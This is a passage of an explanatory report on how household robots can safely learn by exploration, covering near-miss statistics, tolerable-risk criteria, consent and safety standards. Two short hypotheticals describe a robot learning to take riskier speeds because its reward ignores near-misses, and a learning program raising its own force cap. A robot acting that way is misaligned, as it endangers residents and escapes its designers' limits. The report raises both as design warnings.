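| Heavy (ξ = 0.2, s = 1.6 mm) | 9 |

With the bounded curve, the largest possible excess is exactly 10 mm, so the tea reaches the rim but never goes over. The full list of 50 excesses contains more information than their mean, but not enough to determine which curve is right. An estimate of ξ from 50 values has a standard error of about 0.14, so neither −0.25 nor 0.2 is clearly different from zero.

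The robot could narrow the range by setting the warning level further below the rim, so that it counts more near-misses. But the extra near-misses would come from calmer trips, and may be less useful for predicting how tea behaves just below the rim. These calculations don't apply to a different speed, floor or mug.

### When a lucky run counts as a success

People don't always become more careful after a near-miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied events in which luck helped to avert a failure. They argue that people judge such events as successes and therefore feel safer, even though the calculated risk has not fallen. In one experiment, they told two groups about past failures and told only one of the groups about near-misses as well. That group made riskier choices.

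Some near-misses lead to complacency and others to action. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) explain why in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, which examines decisions about hazards such as a hurricane and a storm near an oil rig. They recommend that people who communicate risks take this difference into account. The messages "tea delivered" and "tea came within 1 mm of spilling" could describe the same run, but a resident might well react differently to them.

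A robot rewarded only for completed tasks could make a similar mistake for a simpler reason. It gets the same reward whether the tea stayed 20 mm or 1 mm below the rim, so near-misses don't affect what it learns. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point, driving faster earns another 0.01 because the tea is hotter, and a spill loses 10 points. If the faster speed causes 18 spills in 10,000 trips and the slower one causes none, driving faster loses about 0.008 points per trip on average. But 84% of 100-trip series at the faster speed have no spills, so the faster speed appears to be better. A robot that updates its policy after every 100 trips will usually learn to drive faster.

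This is arithmetic, not an experiment with a robot. A robot can also avoid the problem by learning from the measured gap, as SafeOpt does, instead of only from whether the tea spilled.

The people in the home may be harder to correct. Several of the methods described earlier rely on a resident to approve a higher speed or to stop the robot when it seems dangerous. A resident who has watched the tea slosh up to the rim ten times without spilling may become more willing to approve that speed, even though the measurements are a reason to slow down.

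### Dangers that give no graded warning

Unlike the tea, many household dangers have no margin that shrinks before the accident. A robot could clean the bath with bleach a hundred times and remove limescale from the taps with an acidic cleaner a hundred times without trouble. If it then uses both in the same basin, they release chlorine gas. The earlier runs were not getting gradually closer to this, and no sensor reading from them would have revealed the danger.

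Manuele describes an industrial death with the same structure. A plant produced a colourless, odourless toxic gas. Its detection system had been deteriorating for years, an auditor had recommended replacing it, and management had cut the maintenance staff. Supervisors also tolerated people entering the area without testing the air first. Then the detectors and the alarm failed, and someone walked in and died. The many earlier warnings were about the condition of the safeguards, so someone who logged only the gas readings on uneventful days would have recorded no near-misses.

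A stair gate is similar. If the robot leaves the gate open while the toddler is asleep, nothing happens, and the robot records another completed errand. The distance between the child and the stairs does shrink before a fall, but a robot that has already gone to the kitchen doesn't see it.

For dangers like these, the robot can count how often each safeguard fails, even when no one comes close to harm. Suppose it leaves the gate open on one trip in 100, and the toddler is awake and unsupervised near the stairs during one trip in 50. If the two are unrelated, both happen on one trip in 5,000, or about once in 500 days at ten trips a day. But they may well be related. The robot could be most likely to leave the gate open during the morning rush, when the parents are also most distracted. Both would then happen together more often than once in 5,000 trips, and the robot could not tell this from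 the two separate counts.

Counting near-misses also requires someone to know what to count. A robot that hasn't been told that bleach and acid react has no reason to record which cleaner it used last. A person has to give it that fact before it starts cleaning.

### When a robot's near-misses are informative

The evidence from workplaces and roads suggests several conditions:

- The near-miss could have turned into the accident in question by going further in the same direction, as rising tea does.
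- The robot measures how close it came, and it logs every run, including those without a near-miss.
- The sensors cover all the common ways in which the accident happens. In Brown's study, the observers saw few left-turn conflicts, although left turns caused many of the crashes.
- The conditions that produced the near-misses still apply. A count from carpet says little about tiles.
- Nothing interrupted the run before the margin reached its lowest point, or the analysis allows for the interruption.

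A robot can meet all of these conditions and still fit the wrong curve to the tail. The best check is to compare the prediction with real violations, which is possible when violations do little harm. In 5,000 trips with cold water, a risk of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 2 spills on average, and a risk of 18 in 10,000 about 9. A manufacturer could tell these two risks apart fairly well, and could then place more trust in the same method for hot tea in the same mug on the same floors.

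Even a correct spill rate isn't enough to work out how often the robot would scald someone. Wright gives the example of a car and a train colliding at a level crossing. The cause of the collision doesn't determine how bad it is, which depends on things like the train's speed and the number of passengers. Similarly, the harm from spilled tea depends on how hot it is and who is standing nearby. Trips with cold water through an empty flat provide no data on either. They also leave out spills that the victim helps cause, such as when a child runs into the robot and the tea lands on the child.

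## How to put a number on exploration risk

To turn a spill rate into an injury rate, one has to add the chance that a spill hurts somebody. If every trip carries the same risk, the expected number of injuries is

n × p × q,

where n is the number of trips, p is the chance of a violation on each trip, and q is the chance that a violation injures someone.

Suppose the robot carries hot tea 1,000 times a year and spills it on 3 trips in 10,000. (These figures are again invented.) In one spill out of ten, someone is close enough for the tea to reach, and in half of those spills the tea is still hot enough to burn. That makes q 1 in 20, so the household can expect 1,000 × 0.0003 × 0.05 = 0.015 burns a year, or one in about 67 years. Across 10,000 such homes, that is about 150 burns a year.

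Exploration makes some trips riskier than others, which an average over the whole year would hide. If the robot makes 950 trips at a familiar speed, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spill, and 50 trips at new speeds, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the new speeds account for 5% of the trips but 84% of the expected spills.

Injuries also differ in severity. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, often values an injury by how bad people consider it compared with death. If people considered a serious burn a hundredth as bad as a death, one serious burn in every 100 spills would weigh as much as one death in every 10,000 spills. But HSE admits in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) that there is no general agreement on some of the necessary weights, such as how a child's death compares with an elderly person's.

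### Planning for what a failure would hit

Nguyen and colleagues include the probability and severity of harm in the cost of a robot's path. At each step t, the cost is

V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w · Σ Pₜ · S.

V is the cost of moving from one position to the next. Pₜ is the probability that a particular part of the robot harms a particular person or object if the robot fails at that moment, and S is the severity of that harm. The sum covers every combination of a robot part with a person or object, and the mug and the tea count as robot parts. The weight w sets how much safety matters compared with a short path. The best path has the lowest total cost over all steps.

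With this formula, a robot can make a spill less harmful without making it less likely, for instance by holding the mug on the side away from a child. Nguyen and colleagues prefer this to a wide no-go zone around everything, which would restrict the robot more than necessary and might leave it no way through a narrow hallway.

To estimate Pₜ, the program draws a box around the carried object and another around whatever it might hit. It then divides the area where the boxes overlap, seen from above, by the area of the smaller box. If the mug's box covers 64 cm² and 16 cm² of that lies above a child, Pₜ is 25%. If the mug is just beside the child, Pₜ is zero, even though tea can splash sideways.

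In the test, a simulated Franka Panda arm carried an object across a table along four paths. Some objects on the table had a severity of 10 and others 2. The arm made 60 runs on each path and had a 25% chance in each run of dropping the object at a random moment, so there were about 15 drops per path. The weight w was 1.

| Path | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Total cost | Observed safety cost |
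|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one. It predicted similar harm for paths 1 and 3, but the observed harm was eight times as high on path 1 as on path 3. Path 2, the most harmful, has the lowest total cost, so a planner using these settings would have chosen it. Raising w from 1 to 1.2 would have made the planner choose path 3 instead. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancies and suggest better models of what happens after a drop. With so few drops, chance may also have contributed to the discrepancies.

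The study scored finished paths and left building the formula into a planner for future work. It also assumed that the robot knows what every object is and how easily each one breaks.

The main limitation of Pₜ for exploration is that it assumes a failure has already happened. Nguyen and colleagues leave out the chance of failure because they are concerned with failures that nobody can prevent or detect in time. But a robot that tries a higher speed makes a spill more likely, so it would also have to multiply Pₜ by its estimate of that chance. Otherwise, the formula would give the same risk for moving slowly and moving fast along the same path.

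### Translating delta into household risk

In SafeOpt and several related methods, δ is the permitted chance of any violation in a learning run if the assumptions hold, so it looks like a ready-made risk figure.

A household robot has to learn many constraints, though. If it learns 20 in separate, independent runs with δ at 0.05, and the real risk is as high as the theorem allows, the chance of at least one violation is

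1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If robots in 10,000 homes each learn one constraint, about 500 of the learning runs will contain a violation. The true number may be much lower, because the proofs are conservative. It may also be much higher if every robot ships with the same wrong Lipschitz constant.

A manufacturer can choose a smaller δ, which in theory requires surprisingly little extra caution. In the earlier example for the tighter safety formula, a δ of 5% required about 4.2 standard deviations of caution. To keep the total risk for 20 constraints at 5%, each needs a δ of 0.25%, which requires 5.0 standard deviations. Even a δ of 5 in a million, which would keep the chance of any violation across 10,000 homes to 5%, requires only about 6.3.

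But a smaller δ does not reduce the risk from wrong assumptions. If the assumed limit on how fast the gap shrinks is wrong in 1 home out of 100, the theorem's guarantee does not apply to about 100 of the 10,000 homes, whatever δ the manufacturer chose.

Like a failure budget, δ ignores severity. It also ignores the number of failures, so a run with ten spills counts the same as a run with one. Because δ covers the whole learning run, it can't be compared directly with a risk per trip or per year. Over 50 trials, a δ of 5% corresponds to an average risk of about 1 in 1,000 per trial.

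### What counts as a tolerable risk

HSE divides risks into three regions. It regards the highest risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, and usually asks for no further action on the lowest, which it calls "broadly acceptable". People may tolerate the risks in between to gain a benefit, provided those risks are kept as low as reasonably practicable.

For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", HSE puts the upper boundary of tolerable risk at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It considers risks below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. HSE describes both figures as guidelines, and they cover only deaths. The upper figure seems too high for a household robot, because benefits such as hotter tea go mainly to the household.

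HSE's advice on building new homes near chemical plants may be a better model. HSE advises against most housing developments if the yearly risk of death is above 10 in a million, and has no safety objection if it is below 1 in a million. It adjusts these criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes because the people there are more vulnerable. The criteria for a robot in a home with a toddler or a frail grandparent should arguably be adjusted in a similar way.

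The second criterion, *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), has no fixed number. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces it to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Whoever is responsible for a risk must compare it with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

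Suppose a robot exposes each of four residents to a 1 in a million risk of death a year for ten years. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was £1 million for each death prevented, so removing the risk would be worth about £40. A lid for the mug that costs £5 and halves the risk is clearly worth fitting. A £400 sensor that removes the risk completely would cost ten times the benefit, and HSE has no formula for deciding whether that is grossly disproportionate. It only advises that a precaution may cost more when the risk is larger.

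ALARP is a demanding test for exploration, because the simplest precaution is to keep driving at the old speed. The household's tea then arrives a few degrees cooler, and it would be hard to show that this drawback is grossly disproportionate to even a small risk of scalding a child. A robot learning to reach someone who has fallen would have a better case for exploring.

HSE defends ALARP because it lets companies choose their own precautions and leaves room for innovation. ALARP's recent critics are mainly in the nuclear industry and the government. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that the principle sometimes forces risks ever lower for negligible benefit. It proposed that nuclear regulators treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. Under such a rule, a robot manufacturer whose risk was already 1 in a million could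 leave out the £5 lid, which HSE's approach would still require.

Lawyers disagree about the test as well. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a court that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", and the review wants to replace it with a test of what is proportionate. Barristers warn in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* against losing all caution in the search for efficiency. In March 2026, the UK government announced that an expert panel would review how the nuclear sector uses HSE's framework. The government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

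A third criterion compares the robot with dangers that people already live with. In Britain in the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from a gas explosion, gas fire or carbon monoxide poisoning was 1 in 1,510,000. The risk from electricity was about 1 in a million. HSE uses these examples to explain why it considers 1 in a million very low. The nuclear review similarly criticises a radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public, because people already receive about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

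For the mug, the natural comparison is with the residents' own spills. If they carry 1,000 hot drinks a year and spill two, a robot that spills two in 1,000 would be no worse by this standard. It could still burn the child more often, because people watch where the child is and may take more care when the child is close.

Averages can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. The average risk from gas was very low, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. A robot that is harmless in most homes might still be dangerous in the few with a loose floorboard.

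### One limit worked through

Suppose a manufacturer adopts the limit of one death in a million per person per year. Its robot makes 1,000 trials a year, and 1 violation in 10,000 is fatal. If the same resident bears the whole risk, the permitted chance of a violation per trial is

p = 0.000001 / (1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. One home would then have a violation about once in 100 years. Ten thousand homes would have about 100 violations a year, and one death about every 100 years.

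To show that the robot meets this limit, the manufacturer could count trials without a violation. If each trial has a chance p of a violation, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a violation, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that p is no higher than 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a procedure and might conclude that they never would. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 cases.

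For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the rule requires 300,000 trials without a violation, which would take one robot 300 years. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials. A robot that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a violation, while a robot with a violation chance of 1 in a million would succeed about three times out of four.

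The table applies the same calculation to the other criteria:

| Criterion | Yearly risk of death | Permitted violations per trial | Trials without a violation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| HSE's upper figure for new housing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
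| Same risk as gas | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Same number of spills as the residents | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

The last row suggests that the assumed fatality rate is probably much too high for tea. If 1 spill in 10,000 were fatal, a resident exposed to two spills a year would have a 1 in 5,000 risk of dying from them each year, about 300 times the risk from gas, which is hardly believable. The rate might suit a heavy robot that falls down the stairs. If 1 tea spill in a million were fatal, the limit of one death in a million person-years would permit 1 spill in 1,000 trips, and 3,000 trips without a spill would be enough to show that the robot meets that limit.

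The answer therefore depends as much on the fatality rate as on the spill rate. Nobody can measure the fatality rate by experiment, because showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 violations in front of people without a death. A manufacturer would have to estimate it from injury records, and can lower it with a lid or cooler tea. Even at 1 death in a million spills, a limit on deaths alone may permit far more burns than a family would accept. At 1 spill in 1,000 trips and the earlier q of 1 in 20, the household would have a burn about every 20 years.

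Existing experiments are too small to show risks as low as those in the table. The patient with tetraplegia had 564 trials without an unsafe stimulation pattern, which by the rule of three supports an upper limit of about 1 in 190 per trial. The quadrotor's 30 flights support a limit of only about 1 in 10 per flight. These experiments tested whether the methods work, and their designers did not claim to have measured such small risks.

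Even a long record has limited value for an exploring robot. The rule assumes that the chance of a violation stays the same, or at least that the trials are a fair sample of future trips. Making 300,000 trips at 0.6 m/s gives no direct evidence about 0.7 m/s, so the count restarts at zero with every new speed. The manufacturer could instead use the test in furnished flats described earlier, which counts whole learning runs rather than individual trials. At 50 trials per run, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per trial becomes 1 in 2,000 per run. Showing that the robot meets this limit takes 6,000 runs without a violation, which is again 300,000 trials.

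Using measured gaps can reduce the number of trials needed, but the estimate then depends on the shape of the tail of the distribution. HSE's rule for such cases is not to treat "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk", although it accepts that a long, thorough search that finds nothing may be informative.

### Accepting early risk to prevent later harm

A trial that endangers one household may produce data that protect many others. Suppose 1,000 households take part in a year of learning, and exploration exposes one person in each to an extra 10-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of extra deaths is 0.01. If the data then reduce the yearly risk by 1 in a million for one person in each of a million later homes, they prevent an expected one death a year. Even if the lesson has only a 10% chance of working in other homes, the expected benefit in the first year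 is ten times the expected harm.

The main argument for accepting some exploration risk is that delay can also cause harm. HSE makes a related point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by providing light and heat and running life-support machines. According to the nuclear review, regulators who concentrate on each local risk can overlook the risks of doing nothing. If robots could eventually carry hot drinks more safely than tired parents, a year's delay would also lead to some children being burned.

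However, the first households bear the extra risk, while most of the benefit goes to later customers. HSE distinguishes utility-based criteria, which compare total benefits with total costs, from equity-based criteria, which give everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. With enough later customers, a rule based only on utility could justify exposing the first thousand households to almost any risk.

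HSE combines the two. Normally, no benefit justifies a risk in the unacceptable region, but below that boundary, costs and benefits matter more. Under this approach, the extra risk of 10 in a million in the example could be tolerable, but only after the manufacturer had taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

HSE generally doesn't accept short exposure as a reason to omit ordinary precautions, so a short learning phase is a weak defence of the trade. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. HSE allows short periods of otherwise intolerable risk in exceptional cases, such as when emergency services are saving lives, but making a cup of tea hotter isn't an exceptional case.

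Spreading the trials over more homes would make the trade fairer. If 10,000 households share the exploration instead of 1,000, each bears a tenth of the extra risk, and the expected number of deaths stays the same. But this works only if the robots can combine their data. They might share what they learn about how tea sloshes in a common type of mug, but each robot would still have to learn about its own floorboards. That knowledge would be of little use to other households, though the household that took the risk would at least benefit from it.

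A manufacturer has an interest in overestimating the later benefits, so it shouldn't be the only one to assess them. Similarly, the nuclear review accepts that regulators cannot count the health benefits of cleaner power in individual decisions, and recommends that the government consider them when it sets the level of tolerable risk.

The strongest objection to the trade is that the robot can often get the same data more safely. If it could learn the same lesson from cold water in a test flat, the later benefits do not justify using hot tea in a home. The trade makes sense only for things the robot can't learn in a test flat, such as how real children behave around it. Even then, the robot can record much of that behavior while driving at its old speed.

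## What a robot may try in an occupied home

A robot usually cannot use a yearly limit on risk to decide whether to push harder on a stuck drawer while somebody is making breakfast, because it does not know beforehand how likely the push is to hurt someone or how badly. Its designers can instead sort household experiments in advance and set a rule for each kind, such as "try freely below this force" or "never try this".

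What a robot may try in an occupied home depends on whether the harm is reversible, who could get hurt, and whether there would be enough warning to stop in time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, uses similar criteria to judge how serious a risk a type of machine poses. They include how reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, and whether people can avoid or limit it.

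A robot can fail a few times if the harm is reversible, and it can approach a limit without crossing it if there is a good warning. If the harm is permanent and comes without warning, the robot has no safe way to learn the limit itself, so a person has to supply it.

### Six household experiments

| Experiment | Worst plausible harm | Who could get hurt | Warning | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
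| Pushing a stuck drawer | Crushed fingers | Anyone with a hand in the gap | Little before the drawer gives | Explore below a force cap, after checking the gap |
| Carrying cold water | A fall on a wet floor | Anyone who walks there later | Water rises in the mug | A few spills in a closed area |
| Carrying hot tea | A scar | People on the route, above all children | Tea rises, but people may move suddenly | Certified speeds only |
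| Handling a knife | A deep cut | Anyone within reach | The distance shrinks, sometimes very fast | Explore on food, never near people |
| Moving near a crawling child | A crushed hand, or worse | The child | The child may change direction | No exploration |
| Mixing cleaning products | Poisoning | Everyone at home | None | Never |

Suppose a drawer is stuck half open and a robot is trying to push it shut. The robot can raise the force in small steps, and most failed attempts leave the drawer open. The danger comes when the drawer suddenly comes loose. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, pushing with a force of F newtons stores F²/2,000 joules, or 1.8 J at 60 N. If all of that energy goes into a 3 kg drawer, the drawer slams shut at about 1.1 m/s. At 30 N, it would reach half that speed.

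A failure budget suits this experiment because a failed push or a scratch does little harm. But the designer has to supply the force cap, and the robot must look into the gap before it pushes. The drawer may be stuck because a child's hand is in it, and a robot that has learned to push harder when a drawer resists would then press harder on the hand. If the robot can't see what is blocking the drawer, it should ask.

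Cold water in a plastic mug is the best choice for failures the robot causes on purpose. But the puddle remains after the run, and someone who comes home ten minutes later could slip on it. The trial should therefore end only when the floor is dry. Until then, the robot should stay beside the puddle, warn anyone who comes near and start no new run. It should not run these trials on stairs, near electrical sockets or along the route people take to the bathroom at night.

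With *hot tea*, the robot makes the same movements, but a spill can leave a permanent injury. The robot can start somewhat below the speeds that worked with water and go faster only when its measurements show that the next step is safe, with gentle braking as a backup. A designer has to set the limits on temperature, filling level and minimum distance from people. The European regulation also gives manufacturers an order of priority: remove the hazard through design if possible, then add protection, and only then warn users about what remains. Fitting a lid therefore comes before learning how fast the robot can carry an open mug, and with a good lid the robot has little left to explore.

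A robot can use ordinary Bayesian optimization to learn how hard to press a knife on a tomato, since a failure only squashes the tomato, but it should not learn by trial how close the blade may come to a person. If the robot needs a quarter of a second to stop the blade, a hand reaching for a slice at 2 m/s travels 50 cm in that time. The designer should therefore set a minimum distance greater than 50 cm, confine the bare blade to the chopping board, and require a sheath whenever the robot carries the knife elsewhere. The robot can refine its behavior around people by asking residents about hypothetical runs.

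A robot can see a *crawling child* approaching, but much of the distance it needs to keep depends on what the child does next. Suppose the robot drives at 0.6 m/s, reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 30 cm before stopping, which takes 0.8 seconds. A child crawling towards it at 0.5 m/s covers another 40 cm in that time, so the two need to start at least 70 cm apart. If the robot drives at 0.3 m/s, they need about 36 cm, more than two thirds of it because of the child's movement. Slowing down greatly reduces the distance needed but can't eliminate it, and even a stationary robot may topple if the child pulls itself up on it.

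The robot should never try a smaller distance from a child to see what happens. While driving at an approved speed, it can still record how the child moves, and engineers can use the recordings to test a new rule in simulation or with a dummy.

Mixing cleaning products gives no gradual warning of danger, so none of the learning methods applies to it. A list of forbidden combinations is not enough, because people refill bottles and labels fall off. A stricter rule, which is easier to check, is that the robot uses only one product per errand, takes it only from a labelled container, and rinses the surface thoroughly before any other product touches it. The robot may experiment with how hard to scrub, using plain water.

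In all six cases, the fixed limits should be in software that the learning program can't change, as RAX's workspace and joint limits were. Otherwise a program that earns points for shutting drawers may eventually raise its own force cap.

### From an empty room to a full one

Even when an experiment is permitted, the robot should practise in an empty room first, then with harmless substitutes, at capped speed and force, under supervision, and finally around residents. These stages can overlap, since the empty room is also the best place to use the substitutes. Each stage can miss problems that the next one reveals.

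In an empty room, a robot can learn about its wheels, the floor and the furniture. It may not learn that a loose board tips up when somebody stands on the other end. It also won't encounter bags in the hallway, half-open doors or a dog.

A safe substitute lacks the property that makes the real thing dangerous, and the task may depend on that property. A blunt knife slides off a tomato that a sharp one would cut, so practicing with a blunt knife can teach the robot to press too hard. A dummy shows where the robot's arm would hit a person, but it doesn't grab the arm as a person might.

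A speed cap limits harm but can also hide a bad policy. If the learning program commands 1.2 m/s at a corner and the cap holds the robot to 0.3 m/s, every run will look calm until someone raises the cap. The robot should therefore log both the commanded speed and the actual speed, and count any command far above the cap as a near-miss. Slow practice also can't show how the tea moves at 0.8 m/s on the tiles.

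A supervisor can stop the robot, but only while paying attention. If one run in 1,000 needs a stop and the robot makes 50 runs a day, the supervisor has to act about once in 20 days and watch closely the rest of the time. People are bad at watching closely for that long, and the European regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. Residents may also behave more carefully when an engineer is in the room.

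The last stage can miss rare events because it is short. Something that happens once a month on average has about an 80% chance of not happening during a one-week trial. Passing this stage therefore shouldn't give the robot permanent permission. When the home or its residents change, the robot should go back to the stage that covers the change.

Before the trials begin, the household should also know the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Otherwise a run of good luck will make people impatient to skip a stage.

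### Agreement from people who did not buy the robot

An owner who lives alone can agree to a trial that endangers nobody else, but most homes have other people in them at least some of the time.

Parents make decisions about risk for their children every day, including letting them use a playground, but the child benefits from the playground. A child gains nothing from faster tea for the adults, so a parent's permission is a poor justification for letting a robot test faster ways to make it near the child. Permission carries more weight if the robot is learning to keep the stair gate shut, because that protects the child.

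Someone who needs the robot's help to drink or get out of bed may agree to let it try something new because they think refusing would mean losing that help. Their agreement is voluntary only if the robot still offers the old, slow service on the same terms. A resident with dementia may not remember agreeing the day before, so the robot should ask again. It should treat a frightened reaction as a refusal, even if there is a signed consent form.

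Visitors usually don't know that there is anything to agree to. An American product-liability lawyer, writing on the legal news site Mondaq in July 2026, raises the problem of home robots recording video, sound and the faces of guests who never agreed to it. The lawyer is concerned about privacy, but the same guests may also be in the hallway during a speed trial. A visiting nurse or cleaner can't easily refuse, because the home is their workplace.

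One workable rule is to let the robot explore only when everyone present has agreed to that particular experiment. If it counts more people than have agreed, it returns to its approved settings. Because cameras can miscount, residents could also set aside an hour a week for experiments and close the doors to keep others out. A light on the robot could show when it is trying something new.

The European regulation requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to communicate its planned actions, where relevant, to "operators", meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move it. This does not include a guest sitting on the sofa. Another clause applies if neither the operator nor the control system can make sure that the danger zone is empty. The machine must then give a warning signal before it starts, and people must have time to leave. The warning lets a guest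 get out of the way but does not give them a chance to refuse what the robot is about to do.

Research so far offers little help in deciding what a robot may try in an occupied home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while social and ethical questions received less attention.

### Whether to explore near people at all

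Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, argues for keeping robots and people apart until robots are 100% safe. The article responds to a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. If the condition is taken literally, no robot could ever be shown to meet it, because no number of trials without an accident shows that the risk is zero.

A narrower version, which lets tested robots work in homes but forbids them to experiment near people, is easier to defend. Manufacturers would run the experiments in test flats, with paid adults who know about them, and send the results to customers as updates. Residents would get better robots without serving as test subjects, and the hardest questions about consent would not arise.

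The opposing view is that every adaptive robot explores anyway. When it first carries an unfamiliar mug across a newly waxed floor, nobody knows what will happen, whether or not anyone calls it a trial. Even a robot that doesn't learn makes mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would still make 100 mistakes if it acted as intended 99% of the time. On this view, a ban on experiments would mainly encourage companies to call them something else, whereas open experiments at least come with limits, a log and someone to ask for permission.

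The two sides are partly talking about different things. One is a robot doing its job in uncertain conditions, where any data it collects is a by-product. The other is a robot accepting a risk in order to learn. We can tell them apart by asking whether the robot would do the same thing if it could learn nothing from the result. SafeOpt accepts a risk in order to learn when it chooses the most uncertain speed on its list, although a slower one would have delivered the tea.

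Planned trials are the only kind the robot can stop without also stopping its work, so a ban on them is possible. A ban seems right near a crawling child or with a bare knife. For the drawer and the cold water, it would give up useful lessons to prevent harm that simple precautions already make unlikely. But the advocates of openness are right about logging. Residents should be able to find out about both kinds, because an unplanned encounter with a newly waxed floor can hurt someone just as badly as a planned trial.

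Exploration still happens if the manufacturer does it through software updates. Suppose an update makes every robot drive faster and causes spills in one home out of 100. If the manufacturer sends it to 10,000 homes at once, about 100 will have spills. If it sends the update to 300 homes first, there is a 95% chance that at least one will have spills, and on average only three will. This works only if the fault appears quickly and somebody reports it. The 300 households are also taking part in an experiment, so the manufacturer should ask for their consent first.

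### What the rules leave open

The current safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers robots such as mobile servants, including those that touch people. ISO (2014) warned that when the standard came out, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions. A manufacturer therefore could not simply look up how hard a robot may safely collide with a toddler.

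In June 2026, ISO listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft in the approval phase. By August, the testing company Intertek was already calling it "EN ISO 13482:2026" on a webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk, and "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. Both definitions leave the numerical limits to the manufacturer's own risk assessment. According to a footnote, designers should also consider whether data such as limb speeds are suitable for elderly people and children.

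The draft revision has sections on autonomous decisions, speed control and force control, but none of its headings covers learning after the robot is sold. A robot could therefore pass its factory tests and later change its cornering speed, and the headings don't indicate when someone would have to retest it. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a broader objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher. The draft identifies hazards and deals with risk assessment, but Lee objects that it sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of people and robots working together.

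Factories have more detailed guidance. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporates ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on robots that work alongside people. Part 2 contains the contact limits for these robots. These rules are for industrial robots, and a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers robots in the home. A company could start with the industrial limits, but a limit for workers may be much too high for a baby. A limit on contact force also would not specify how a robot may change its behaviour while staying below that limit.

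Many humanoids need power to stay upright, so a stop button that cuts the power during a supervised trial at home may make the robot fall on the child it was about to hit. ISO is developing a standard for such self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at an American automation association, said at an industry event that robots falling when they lose power is one of the new risks the standard has to address. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish around May 2028. The standard applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not to homes.

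Standards are voluntary, although customers and regulators may insist on them. The European regulation is law, and its main provisions apply from 20 January 2027. It addresses learning more directly than the ISO documents do:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this includes the machine's learning phase.
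- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.
- The risk assessment before sale must include hazards that are foreseeable as part of the machine's intended evolution.

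These provisions fit well with permissions that the robot can't alter, but they leave a lot to interpretation. Every trial of a new speed *could* lead to a hazardous situation, even if the probability is one in a million, and the text gives no probability below which this can be ignored. An assessment of intended evolution may also miss a habit that nobody intended, such as carrying the tea over a child's head because that route is shorter.

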